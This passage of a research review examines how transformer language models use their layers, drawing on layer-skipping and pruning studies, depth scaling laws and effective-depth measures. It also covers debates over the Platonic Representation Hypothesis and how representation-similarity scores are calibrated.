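Loss is the model's average penalty for errors in predicting the next token. The last row follows from how the layers' errors add up. In the averaging account, the total error shrinks as 1/√ℓ, just as noise does when a wide layer averages over copied neurons. Close to its minimum, loss rises with the square of the error, so the loss due to this error shrinks as 1/ℓ. On a smooth path, each step has an error of about 1/ℓ², and the sum of ℓ independent errors grows only as √ℓ. The total error is then √ℓ × 1/ℓ² = 1/ℓ^1.5, so the loss due to it shrinks as 1/ℓ³.

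Liu and colleagues tested these predictions by training small residual networks, with 6 to 48 layers, to imitate a network of 128 layers. When the large network repeated one layer throughout, which produces a smooth path, the exponent reached about 3 by the end of training. When every layer of the large network had its own random weights, the exponent stayed close to 1. But the smooth-path networks also had an exponent near 1 early in training, so an exponent of 1 in a real language model could result from either averaging or unfinished training.

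### Skipping layers in Llama and Qwen

Csordás and colleagues focused on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ran it on ten school mathematics problems from GSM8K. For each layer, they divided the length of the vector it adds by the length of the residual stream it adds to. The ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, fell sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. The direction of the updates changed at the same point. Through much of the first half, the updates pointed partly against the existing stream, which suggests that these layers erase features. In the second half, they pointed along the stream and so strengthened features already there.

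A small update can still matter, so the researchers also skipped each layer in turn and measured how much the later layers' outputs changed. Skipping a layer in the second half affected later layers much less than skipping one in the first half, but it changed the next-token prediction about as much. The late layers therefore contribute to the prediction, mostly without building on one another's results. The researchers then skipped layers only at earlier tokens and looked for effects at later ones. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top.

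One explanation is that the second half of the model mainly adjusts the probabilities of the next token. Csordás and colleagues tested this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. These early predictions began to resemble the final one around the middle of the model. This division between the two halves also fits multilingual evidence that abstract content peaks in the middle layers.

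If a model combines intermediate results, questions with more steps should make greater use of late layers. Csordás and colleagues summarised this in a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect eₗ on later tokens:

depth score = Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ

In a model with four layers, layer effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give a score of 2, and equal effects give 2.5. The score did not rise with the number of linked facts in questions from the MQuAKE dataset, or with the difficulty of competition problems from the MATH dataset. The test used only 20 examples per level and combined effects at several positions in each answer, so it could have missed a modest shift.

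The Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters behaved similarly, although the contrast between their two halves was weaker. The 32-billion-parameter model was an exception because it used all of its layers. Its layers seemed to work separately until about layer 40 of 64, where the model started to combine information from earlier tokens, mostly in a single layer.

Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. They fitted about 1,340 linear maps, one for each pair of layers, to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. Layers matched best at equal relative depth, so layer 14 of the smaller model corresponded roughly to layer 24 of the larger one. If the larger model had used its 20 extra layers to build new features on top of the old ones, its early layers should have matched the smaller model's layers with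 the same numbers, and its last layers should have been hard to predict.

The result favours stretching over composition, but the test used one pair of models, and the larger model is also wider. The maps could also miss a new feature completely and still have a relative error of only 10% if that feature accounts for 1% of the squared length of the residual stream.

### Even updates and the inverse depth law

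Liu and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer turns a token's representation. They started with Pythia-410m, a small open model with 24 layers, and 2 million tokens of web text. The first and last layers turned the representation by nearly 90°. For 99.6% of tokens, the layers in between all turned it by similar angles, very roughly 26° each. The other 0.4% hardly changed in the later middle layers, and the ones the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. Under compositional assembly, many easy tokens should have stopped changing early.

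Across Pythia models of different depths, the average turn in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. Successive updates were nearly at right angles, which is evidence against a smooth path. Averaging is still possible, because although it implies that similar layers push in similar directions, the direction they share can be weak. If 24 updates have equal length and the cosine between any two is 0.1 (an angle of 84°), their common direction accounts for 73% of the squared length of their sum, because the unrelated parts largely cancel. Liu and colleagues measured these angles only between neighbouring layers, so they did not show that such a common direction exists.

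They also estimated how loss depends on depth, using results reconstructed from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, which trained many language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the formula

L = A/m^a + B/ℓ^b + C/D^c + L₀

where m is width, ℓ is the number of layers, D is the amount of training text and L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid. After they dropped the 40 points with the highest loss, 203 remained. The depth exponent b was 1.2 ± 0.3. When they left the first and last layers out of the count, it was 1.1 ± 0.2. Both values are consistent with averaging and far from the 3 that a fully trained smooth path would produce.

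The estimate is less certain than the good fit suggests. Depth and width rose together in the Chinchilla models, so the fit can separate their effects only by assuming that they add. Liu and colleagues also repeated the fit on 200 resampled versions of the data and got an average exponent of 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02. That spread is hard to reconcile with a standard error of 0.3, and it is safer to rely on the wider range.

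An exponent of 1 means that doubling the depth halves the part of the loss that comes from limited depth. Suppose a model with 24 layers has a loss of 2.50, of which 0.12 comes from its limited depth. With 48 layers of the same width, that part falls to 0.06 and the total to 2.44, an improvement of 2.4%. Each middle layer in the deeper model turns the representation about half as far. Doubling again to 96 layers lowers the loss by only 0.03, and adding any number of layers beyond 48 can lower it by at most 0.06. With an exponent of 3, the first doubling would have reduced the part due to limited depth to 0.015.

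Doubling the depth at constant width leaves the width part of the loss unchanged. The fitted width exponent was also close to 1, so halving both parts requires doubling both depth and width, which takes eight times as many parameters. The part of the loss that depends on model size would then fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of the parameter count. Liu and colleagues point out that this exponent, 1/3, is close to the 0.34 that the Chinchilla team measured.

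### Effective depth across sizes, training and tasks

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tested whether larger models use a greater share of their layers. They define effective depth as the layer at which a model switches from building features to refining its prediction. They located it in three ways: where the updates begin to reinforce the residual stream, where the gap between the logit lens prediction and the final prediction has fallen to half its maximum, and where the lens's five most likely tokens start to overlap with the final five. The table gives the results for the instruction-trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, with layers numbered from zero and the share of the model's depth in brackets.

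| Parameters | Layers | Updates reinforce the stream | Half the gap has closed | Likeliest tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 20 (0.75) | 22 (0.82) | 23 (0.86) |
| 7 billion | 28 | 20 (0.75) | 25 (0.93) | 26 (0.96) |
| 14 billion | 48 | 32 (0.69) | 41 (0.88) | 45 (0.96) |
| 32 billion | 64 | 46 (0.73) | 58 (0.92) | 60 (0.95) |

The number of effective layers more than doubles from the smallest model to the largest, but their share of all layers changes little. Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models repeat the same pattern over more layers. Both logit lens measures do rise somewhat with size. Most of that rise occurs between the two smallest models, which have the same number of layers, so greater depth can't be the cause.

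Hu and colleagues also compared the Qwen models with versions trained on long written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and found no clear increase in effective depth. These versions probably reason better because they write more intermediate steps, each of which gives the model another pass through all its layers.

Task difficulty had no consistent effect on where the switch occurred. In the 14-billion-parameter instruction-trained model, the switch occurred by the first measure at layer 27 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, at layer 32 on GSM8K, and at layer 30 on AIME24, a set of much harder competition problems. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures can be erratic. For one small model, the second measure gave layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME24.

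These three tasks differ in many ways besides the number of steps they need, and the measures are averages over whole answers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses a more controlled test based on short family stories. In the simplest kind, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model must identify Elizabeth as Michael's daughter. Longer stories link up to ten relations, and every answer is a single token.

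In most of the smaller models, accuracy under the logit lens started to rise at the same layer regardless of the story's length. In several larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, it started to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Curth and colleagues call this limited evidence that models use more of their depth for harder cases. In Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy on ten-step stories fell from about 50% at intermediate layers to 10% at the last layer, perhaps partly because the model had learned to expect a different prompt format.

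The difference between short and long stories became clearer when Curth and colleagues trained all the parameters of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in their training set. Models in which only the attention weights changed kept their language ability and handled the longer stories, but reached their answers at similar layers regardless of story length.

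Other experiments also suggest that training affects how a model uses its depth. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, the models used later layers for later steps of a calculation, but further training an existing Llama model on arithmetic had little such effect. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) compared standard models with models that gain layers during training and models that run the same block of layers several times. It reports that both alternatives relied more on their late layers than the standard models did, and that combining the two approaches gave the best reasoning results.

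### Similarity that the residual stream creates by itself

Neighbouring layers of a language model usually have very similar representations, partly because each layer's representation in a residual stream is the previous layer's plus a single update. Researchers often treat this similarity as a sign of redundancy. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, calculated how much similarity the residual stream alone creates. They define "effective depth" as 1 divided by the average CKA score over all pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself, which differs from the quantity Hu and colleagues measured. For a 32-layer model, it would be 32 if the layers' representations were unrelated and 1 if they were all the same.

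Now suppose that no layer repeats any other, and each adds an update of the same size that is unrelated to the rest. Layers i and j, with i the earlier, then share i updates, and their CKA is i/j. Layers 10 and 11 score 0.91, and layers 1 and 32 score 0.03. Over all pairs of L layers the average is (L + 1)/2L, so

effective depth = 2L / (L + 1)

This is 1.94 for 32 layers and stays below 2 for any number of layers, so a low value can't show that most of the layers are idle.

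Gahtan and colleagues measured sixteen language models, and fifteen fell 20% to 44% below this reference value. The exception, Gemma 3 12B, also fell below it once they corrected for unusually large activations. Correlations between the layers' updates largely explained the shortfall, while differences in the size of the updates did not. The updates therefore resemble one another, even though Liu and colleagues found neighbouring ones almost at right angles. Both findings can hold because CKA ignores rotation, so two layers that write the same information in perpendicular directions can have a CKA of 1.

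Models with random weights served as a baseline, showing how much redundancy appears without training. The table lists the results for three models, converted to effective depths.

| Model | Layers | Random weights | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 1.51 | 1.08 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 1.15 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1.12 | 1.47 |

All six values are tiny compared with the number of layers, so the residual architecture produces much of the redundancy on this measure. But training made the layers of the Qwen model more alike and those of the Llama model more distinct, and it hardly changed the OLMo model.

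The baseline explains only part of what Csordás and colleagues found. If every layer added an unrelated update of equal length, the length of the residual stream would grow as the square root of the layer number. The relative size of an update would then fall gradually, from 18% at layer 30 to 14% at layer 50. The sudden drop near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B must have another cause, presumably training. Liu and colleagues' finding that updates shrink in deeper models needs a similar control, because developers often give deeper models smaller updates from the start.

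### Removing layers on easy and hard tasks

Deleting layers tests redundancy more directly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any single layer except the first hardly affected a transformer's ability to predict text. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found that models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy when a layer was deleted or two adjacent layers were swapped, and that models with more layers were more robust.

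Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted the block of layers whose input and output were most alike, then briefly retrained the model. Llama 2 70B could lose nearly half of its 80 layers before its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU dropped to the level of guessing. The limit was about 35% for Mistral 7B and 20% for the Qwen models. Within the Llama 2 family, the larger and deeper models could lose more of their layers. Gromov and colleagues suggest that deeper models have more layers to spare, or that smaller models were trained more for their size and so have fewer redundant parameters.

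In the same experiments, however, removing more layers steadily increased the error in predicting ordinary text, even while the MMLU score stayed flat. A multiple-choice score can miss this kind of damage because it depends only on which option has the highest probability. If the probability of the correct option falls from 70% to 40% and every other option remains below 40%, the score does not change. Removing any layers hurt performance on GSM8K and HellaSwag.

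How important a layer appears can depend on how answers are scored, even when the questions stay the same. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU. When they compared the probabilities of the answer options, only the earliest layers seemed important. When the models had to write out their answers, removing middle or late layers also lowered scores substantially.

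Performance on mathematics depended heavily on particular layers. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025), removing a critical layer cut performance on mathematics by 60% to 80%, whereas the worst losses on a test of factual recall were 10% to 30%. Song and colleagues found that removing layer 6, 23 or 35 from Qwen3-8B sharply reduced its accuracy on GSM8K, by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases. Layer 35 is the model's last, which most studies already treat as special, but layers 6 and 23 are well inside the model.

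Removing layers damaged long reasoning even more. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen3-8B's MMLU score fell only gradually as they removed layers, but its accuracy on AIME24 was close to zero once they had removed 10% of them. When they removed a single layer, accuracy on AIME24 collapsed in one comparison, but in their main experiments the model still largely benefited from longer reasoning. With two or three layers removed, longer reasoning helped little or not at all. Further training on up to 10,000 examples did not restore the ability.

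Part of this fragility could come from small errors that accumulate. Suppose removing a layer raises the chance of a fatal mistake at each step from 0.1% to 0.3%. A one-step answer is almost as reliable as before, but the chance of completing 1,000 steps without such a mistake falls from 37% to 5%. The layer would not need a special role in reasoning for its removal to have this effect.

But removing layers also damaged calculations that need only a one-token answer. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tested models on questions such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?", which have single-digit answers. With a quarter of the layers removed, accuracy averaged 29% across three model families, and retraining recovered only part of the loss. Removing certain single layers also caused models to leave brackets unclosed in computer code, but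 their ability to summarise news articles was mostly stable.

Even much more retraining may not restore a model's arithmetic ability after layers are removed. Shrestha and colleagues tested a public version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been trained on about 94 billion tokens after half its layers were removed. It answered 13% of the arithmetic questions correctly, compared with 58% for the original model, and did not recover when the researchers trained it further. They consider this evidence only suggestive, because the shortened model's developers had chosen the layers and training data differently than the researchers did. In a more controlled test, they removed layers from a Llama model and retrained all its remaining parameters on GSM8K solutions generated by the original model. Accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, still well below the original's 79.3%.

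These losses are difficult to explain if all the middle layers do the same work. With 22 interchangeable layers, removing any one should increase the depth part of the loss by only about 5%. Liu and colleagues allow for a weaker form of composition that fits better. In this form, layers are grouped by function, and averaging happens within each group. When they traced how Pythia-12b completes a sentence about the city where the Space Needle stands, they found an early group that retrieved information about the tower and a later group that extracted "Seattle". A group that handles arithmetic might contain only one or two layers. Little ordinary text requires arithmetic, so such a group could be essential to a calculation and still have almost no effect on the average loss used to derive the depth exponent.

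## Whether independently trained models grow more alike as they improve

Extra width and depth can make a network's representations more redundant, and may also affect how closely they resemble those of other networks. There is no obvious reason for two networks with different designs and training data to represent the same inputs in the same way. If their representations become more alike as the networks improve, something in the data or the training must be causing it.

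### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". "Reality" here means the joint probability distribution of the events that produce the data. They named the idea the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same event. The hypothesis claims both that strong models come to represent inputs alike and that what they share reflects the world behind the data.

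*Reality and Practice*, a philosophical reply, accepts the first claim but argues that the second doesn't follow from the mathematics. The similarity measures compare only relations between inputs, and the endpoint Huh and colleagues derive is a statistic about which things occur together. Models that converged on the way people use words and pictures would give the same results. The experiments below mainly test the first claim.

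In their best-known test, Huh and colleagues gave vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. They used the mutual nearest-neighbour score, with k = 10, to measure how far each pair of models agreed on which items were close together. They measured a language model's ability by how well it predicted 4 million tokens of web text. Better language models agreed more closely with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Agreement was higher for CLIP, a vision model trained on images together with their captions, but fell after CLIP was trained further on image classification alone.

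"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also compared 78 vision models with one another. Models that could solve many tasks had similar representations, while weak models differed from the strong ones and from each other.

The scores between vision and language models are low. A typical score is 0.135, for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA 3B, which means that the two models share on average 1.35 of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours, so the agreement is above chance but far from complete.

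Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Their multitask scaling hypothesis is that each added task rules out some representations, leaving fewer that can support all the tasks. Their capacity hypothesis is that if a best representation exists, large networks are more likely to be able to express it, whereas two small networks may settle on different approximations. They also argue that networks tend towards simple solutions, and that larger networks do so more strongly. They expect some limits to convergence because models that receive different information may never match completely. For example, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

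### What larger networks might converge to

The capacity hypothesis does not specify what the best representation would be, but contexture theory offers a mathematical answer. Zhai (2025) argues in the doctoral thesis *Contextures* that a network learns its representation from the association between each input and a second variable, called the context. The context is the label for an image classifier and the caption for CLIP.

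The theory looks for pairs of functions, one of the input and one of the context, that predict each other as well as possible. For any function g of the context, let

(Tg)(x) = the average of g(a) over the contexts a that occur with input x

The best pairs are the top singular functions of T. Except for a trivial constant pair, each pair's singular value is the correlation between its two functions. In a small example, there are four equally common kinds of picture, and the context is a single word. The table shows how often each word accompanies each kind of picture.

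| Picture | "cat" | "dog" | "car" | "lorry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 60% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Dog | 30% | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Car | 5% | 5% | 60% | 30% |
| Lorry | 5% | 5% | 30% | 60% |

Let g be 1 for the animal words and −1 for the vehicle words. Its average is 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.8 for either animal picture and −0.8 for either vehicle picture, so the distinction between animals and vehicles has a singular value of 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.3 for both cat against dog and car against lorry. A network with room for only one feature does best to encode animal against vehicle, and a network with room for three can encode all three distinctions.

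Zhai proves that many common training objectives reach their optimum exactly when the network captures the top singular functions. These functions depend on the data and the context, not on the network's design. A larger network can approximate them more closely, so two large networks trained with the same context should approach the same functions. In a shorter paper, also titled *Contextures*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude that once the approximation is good, further size brings diminishing returns and progress requires better contexts.

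This supports a narrower kind of convergence than the Platonic one. A language model that predicts the next word and a vision model that matches altered copies of an image have different contexts, and the theory gives them the same target only if those contexts produce the same functions. Even with one context, the theory determines which features a network encodes but not how strongly it encodes each one. Two networks could both learn the three distinctions above, but if one encoded "animal against vehicle" ten times as strongly, the distances between inputs would differ between the networks, and perhaps the nearest neighbours would too. Shi and colleagues proved a result of this kind for linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress an input and reconstruct it using only weighted sums. For these networks, the training procedure determines whether separate runs produce the same distances.

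### Why wide and deep models look alike by chance

One has to know how similar unrelated models would appear before asking why larger models have more similar representations. Gröger and colleagues showed that under CKA, the measure based on tables of inner products between inputs, the apparent similarity of unrelated models depends on their width.

Take two models of width d whose activations for n inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. In each model's table, the entry for an input paired with itself is about d, and every other entry varies around zero with variance d. When one multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results, the products off the diagonal roughly cancel, but the n products on the diagonal are each about d². The squared entries of either table add up to about nd² on the diagonal and n²d elsewhere. So

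chance CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (d + n)

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models of width 384 would score 0.27, and two of width 4,096 would score 0.80. Activations in real models vary in fewer independent directions than the model's width, which lowers the chance level, but the chance level still tends to rise with width. The neighbour score's chance level doesn't depend on width. It is k/(n − 1), or about 0.0098 in this test.

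Depth adds a second bias. Researchers seldom know in advance which layers will match, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so their highest score tends to be higher by chance alone. In simulations with unrelated random data, Gröger and colleagues found higher maximum scores for models with 128 layers than for models with 2. The effect grows slowly with the number of pairs. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, going from 288 pairs to 1,920 would raise the expected maximum by only about half a standard deviation, so width is probably the larger source of bias.

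Their correction handles both biases. They shuffle the captions so that each image has a random partner, using the same shuffle at every layer, and again record the highest score over all pairs of layers. After many shuffles they find a threshold t that about 95% of these scores do not exceed. The calibrated version of the original score s is

(s − t) / (1 − t), or 0 if s is below t

Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.70 with a threshold of 0.60. The large model's raw score is 0.30 higher, but both calibrated scores are 0.25.

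Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs, each combining one of 12 language models with one of 17 vision models, using the original 1,024 images and captions. The correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no agreement after correction. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours without converging on distances or on the overall layout.

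A correlation of 0.45 is weaker evidence of a trend than 0.86, but it isn't evidence of no trend. The 204 pairs contain only 12 language models. With 12 independent points, a correlation of 0.45 or stronger, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in seven.

Shi and colleagues also showed that calibrating the maximum score across layers can remove a real trend, because the layer with the highest true match need not be the one with the highest chance score. For example, one layer of a model might score 0.50 with a chance level of 0.10, while another scores 0.45 purely by chance. The maximum is 0.50 and the threshold is about 0.45, so the calibrated score is 0.09. Calibrating the first layer alone would give 0.44. If larger models have more layers with high chance scores, their calibrated scores will fall even if the real match improves.

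In the original LLaMA family, calibration changed the CKA trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the features of single models. When they fixed the comparison at the middle or last layer and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, calibration did not change the sign of the trend with language-model size. It is therefore still an open question whether models converge on an overall layout.

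### Fifteen million candidates instead of a thousand

The neighbour score survives, but the agreement it measures may be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave*, by Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, points out that among only 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are often not very near. Two models may both pick a vaguely similar picture because nothing closer is available. The researchers kept the same 1,024 items as queries but searched for neighbours in larger collections, called galleries, of up to 15 million image-caption pairs. The table shows the scores for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA 3B, with chance levels and approximate ratios calculated from k and the gallery size.

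| Gallery size | k | Raw score | Chance level | Score ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.135 | 0.0098 | 14 |
| 15 million | 10 | 0.008 | 0.00000067 | 12,000 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.00098 | 59 |
| 15 million | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000000067 | 15,000 |

The raw score for ten neighbours fell by 94%, while its ratio to the score expected by chance rose more than 800-fold. Koepke and colleagues give the ratio itself as about 800, which is consistent with the chance level for a gallery of 1 million. They consider the ratio irrelevant because identical representations would agree on neighbours in a gallery of any size.

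A simple model shows how the score can drop when neither network changes. Suppose two networks sort all inputs into the same 100 equal categories but arrange the members of each category independently. With about 1,000 items, each category has only ten members, so the two lists of ten neighbours almost coincide and the score is nearly 1. With 1 million items, each category has 10,000 members, and two independent choices of ten overlap so little that the score falls to 0.001. If k, the number of neighbours, grows with the gallery to stay at 1% of the items, the score stays high. Koepke and colleagues found this kind of stability in their data at k = n/100.

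The drop in agreement shows that the two models don't share a fine arrangement, but their coarse agreement may still be real. Shi and colleagues prove a compatible result. With k fixed, enlarging the gallery shortens the distances over which the models are compared, which explains at least part of the drop.

The rising ratio suggests that the models agree on something finer than fixed categories. In the simple model, once categories are much larger than k, the ratio to chance stays at 100 however large the gallery becomes, but in the real data it reached about 12,000. Much of this may come from near-copies. Koepke and colleagues removed duplicates, but report that most of the remaining matches in the large galleries were duplicates their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently. The largest gallery also came from a different source than the smaller ones,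 so size was not the only difference.

Scores fell much less when both models processed the same kind of data. In the same large galleries, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the fine arrangement inside each model is not just noise. One of these baselines is easy because it compares two sizes of OpenLLaMA, but another compares DINOv2 with CLIP's vision model, which was trained quite differently.

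Short captions could explain the gap, because a caption that names a car seldom describes its angle. To test this, Koepke and colleagues used a Gemini model to write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet images. They compared models using CKA and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the rank order of all the distances in one model with that in the other. Agreement between images and text rose as captions lengthened to 100 to 250 words, then changed little. At that point, it reached 83% to 92% of the level between vision models on CKA, but only 51% to 58% on RSA.

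They describe the result as shared coarse structure with separate fine structure, but this simplifies their figures a little. When they compared only images of the same class, RSA reached 77% to 85% of the level between vision models, a higher share than for the whole collection. Much of the disagreement must therefore be about how individual images relate to images of other classes.

The trend with language ability also depended on the number of neighbours compared, k, relative to the size of the gallery. With k = 10, the trend was clear in the small gallery but disappeared in a gallery of 1 million. It returned when k was 1% of the gallery. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the trend that Huh and colleagues found, and that survived Gröger and colleagues' calibration, is a trend in fairly coarse similarity.

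### Newer language models and better captions

The hypothesis predicts that the trend will continue as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues measured 55 language models on the original images and captions, then tested whether a line fitted to the models in the 2024 study could predict the scores of stronger ones. It could not on any of four tests of knowledge and reasoning, where R² ranged from −0.58 to −1.75. A negative R² means that the line predicted the newer models' scores less accurately than their own average would have, and at −1.75 its squared errors were 2.75 times as large. Agreement with DINOv2 seemed to level off.

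Instruction training was not the cause, because the trend line didn't fit base models either. But the result depended on how the researchers measured ability. For HellaSwag and the prediction of Wikipedia text, R² was positive, at 0.30 and 0.49, so the old trend partly continued. The researchers also kept the vision model fixed at DINOv2. A language model's representations can't keep growing more similar to those of a vision model that has stopped improving, and the levelling-off might look different if both models had improved.

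The correlation also depends on the captions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model, on several sets of captioned images. The correlation between a language model's agreement with DINOv3 and its MMLU score was 0.46 on Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy, and 0.26 on another set of short captions, which was not statistically significant. It was 0.66 on DOCCI, whose captions are detailed and written by people. After a language model cut the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length, the correlation was still 0.59, which suggests that clean, visual content matters more than length.

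This result weakens the case that convergence has stopped, but it doesn't test that directly. Herbst and colleagues' set of models includes older families such as BLOOMZ, and a correlation across old and new models can be positive even if the newest ones have levelled off. The correlation also depends on which ability is tested. On DOCCI, it was 0.73 for ARC, a test of science questions, but not significant for GSM8K, a mathematics test. World knowledge plausibly overlaps with what images show much more than arithmetic does.

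Herbst and colleagues also provide reference points for judging these scores. On DOCCI and another set of human-written captions, separately trained vision and text models scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP's own image and text encoders scored with each other, even though CLIP is explicitly trained to align the two. Pairs of models for the same kind of data scored around 0.5. On the Wikipedia captions, about 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement between images and text, although the language models have 1,536 to 5,120. The best match was never at the last layer.

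### Agreement on links but not on distances

The neighbour score, which survived, and CKA, which weakened, differ in two ways. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers the whole collection and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances, to try to separate the two differences.

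The score is based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the inputs with the smallest total length. To build it, one goes through the possible links from shortest to longest and keeps only those that join two groups not yet connected. A tree on n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of these that two models' trees have in common.

After the same kind of calibration, the tree score exceeded chance for all of the same 204 model pairs and generally rose with model size within each family of language models. You et al. conclude that models converge, both locally and globally, on which items belong together.

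They then gave each shared link a weight that falls as the two models disagree about its length:

weight = exp(−|log(length in model A / length in model B)| / τ)

The lengths are first rescaled to make the models comparable. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. At τ = 1, the neighbour score kept 85.6% of its original value and the tree score kept 83.0%. At τ = 0.1, they kept 39.2% and 34.9%, and at τ = 0.01, both kept less than 6%. The increase with model size also flattened as the test became stricter.

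The formula itself causes part of that decline. At τ = 0.01, two lengths that differ by 10% receive a weight of less than 0.0001. The figures for the looser settings would fit a typical mismatch of very roughly 10% to 17%, so the lengths of shared links do not differ wildly between models. That closeness may not mean much, because distances between points in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar anyway. The flattening of the trend is more informative, because stricter scoring lowers every score but does not necessarily remove the advantage of larger models.

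It is doubtful that the tree measures global structure, because it includes the link from every input to its nearest neighbour. The procedure reaches this link before the input's other links, which are all longer, so the input is still unconnected and the procedure must keep the link. Two inputs can contribute the same link only if each is the other's nearest neighbour, so in a tree on 1,024 inputs, at least 512 of the 1,023 links are nearest-neighbour links.

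Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour links made up a higher proportion, about 88%, of the links that vision and language models shared. The other shared links were more numerous than chance would produce, but they showed no established trend with model size. The large share of nearest-neighbour links would also explain why the tree score and the neighbour score were so closely correlated (0.968 across the 204 pairs).

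You and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They use "global" to mean that the links together connect every input, and they acknowledge that single links may be short. A tree must include links between distant clusters, which a list of near neighbours may lack. But these links have little effect on the score. If 1,000 inputs form ten tight clusters of 100, the tree has 990 links inside clusters and only 9 between them. Two models could arrange the clusters completely differently and still share more than 99% of their links. The tree score therefore adds little evidence that models agree on the large-scale layout.

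### Size and ability in 23 language models

Comparisons between language models avoid the gap between pictures and captions and can give a different pattern. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that open models agree strongly on how sentence representations are arranged overall but less on local structure, which is nearly the reverse of the Aristotelian hypothesis. Both findings can be right, since models trained on overlapping text are more likely to share an overall arrangement than a text model and an image model are.

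*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compares 23 base models from six families, with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in five others that drew attention to the word's category, sensory properties, typical situation, emotional associations or place in general knowledge. They subtracted each word's representation in the neutral prompt from its representation in each of the other prompts to measure how far, and in what direction, that prompt moved it. They tested whether two models move the same words in related ways, using a version of CKA corrected for small samples and calibrated by shuffling.

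The models shared this structure. The researchers could use the pattern of movements in one model to predict how another would move words they had held back. These predictions were clearly better than those made with shuffled patterns. The words' representations were also similar, with CKA above 0.7 for most pairs of models at the same relative depth. This fits the earlier evidence that deeper models spread similar processing over more layers.

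Hu and colleagues compared the other models with Qwen2.5-32B, which had the highest MMLU score in the set. A model's CKA with Qwen2.5-32B correlated with its own MMLU score at 0.78. The correlation with parameter count was 0.31 and not statistically significant. On a second measure, which compares the main directions of movement, the correlations were 0.81 for MMLU score and 0.67 for parameter count, both significant. MMLU score therefore predicted similarity to Qwen2.5-32B better than parameter count did on both measures.

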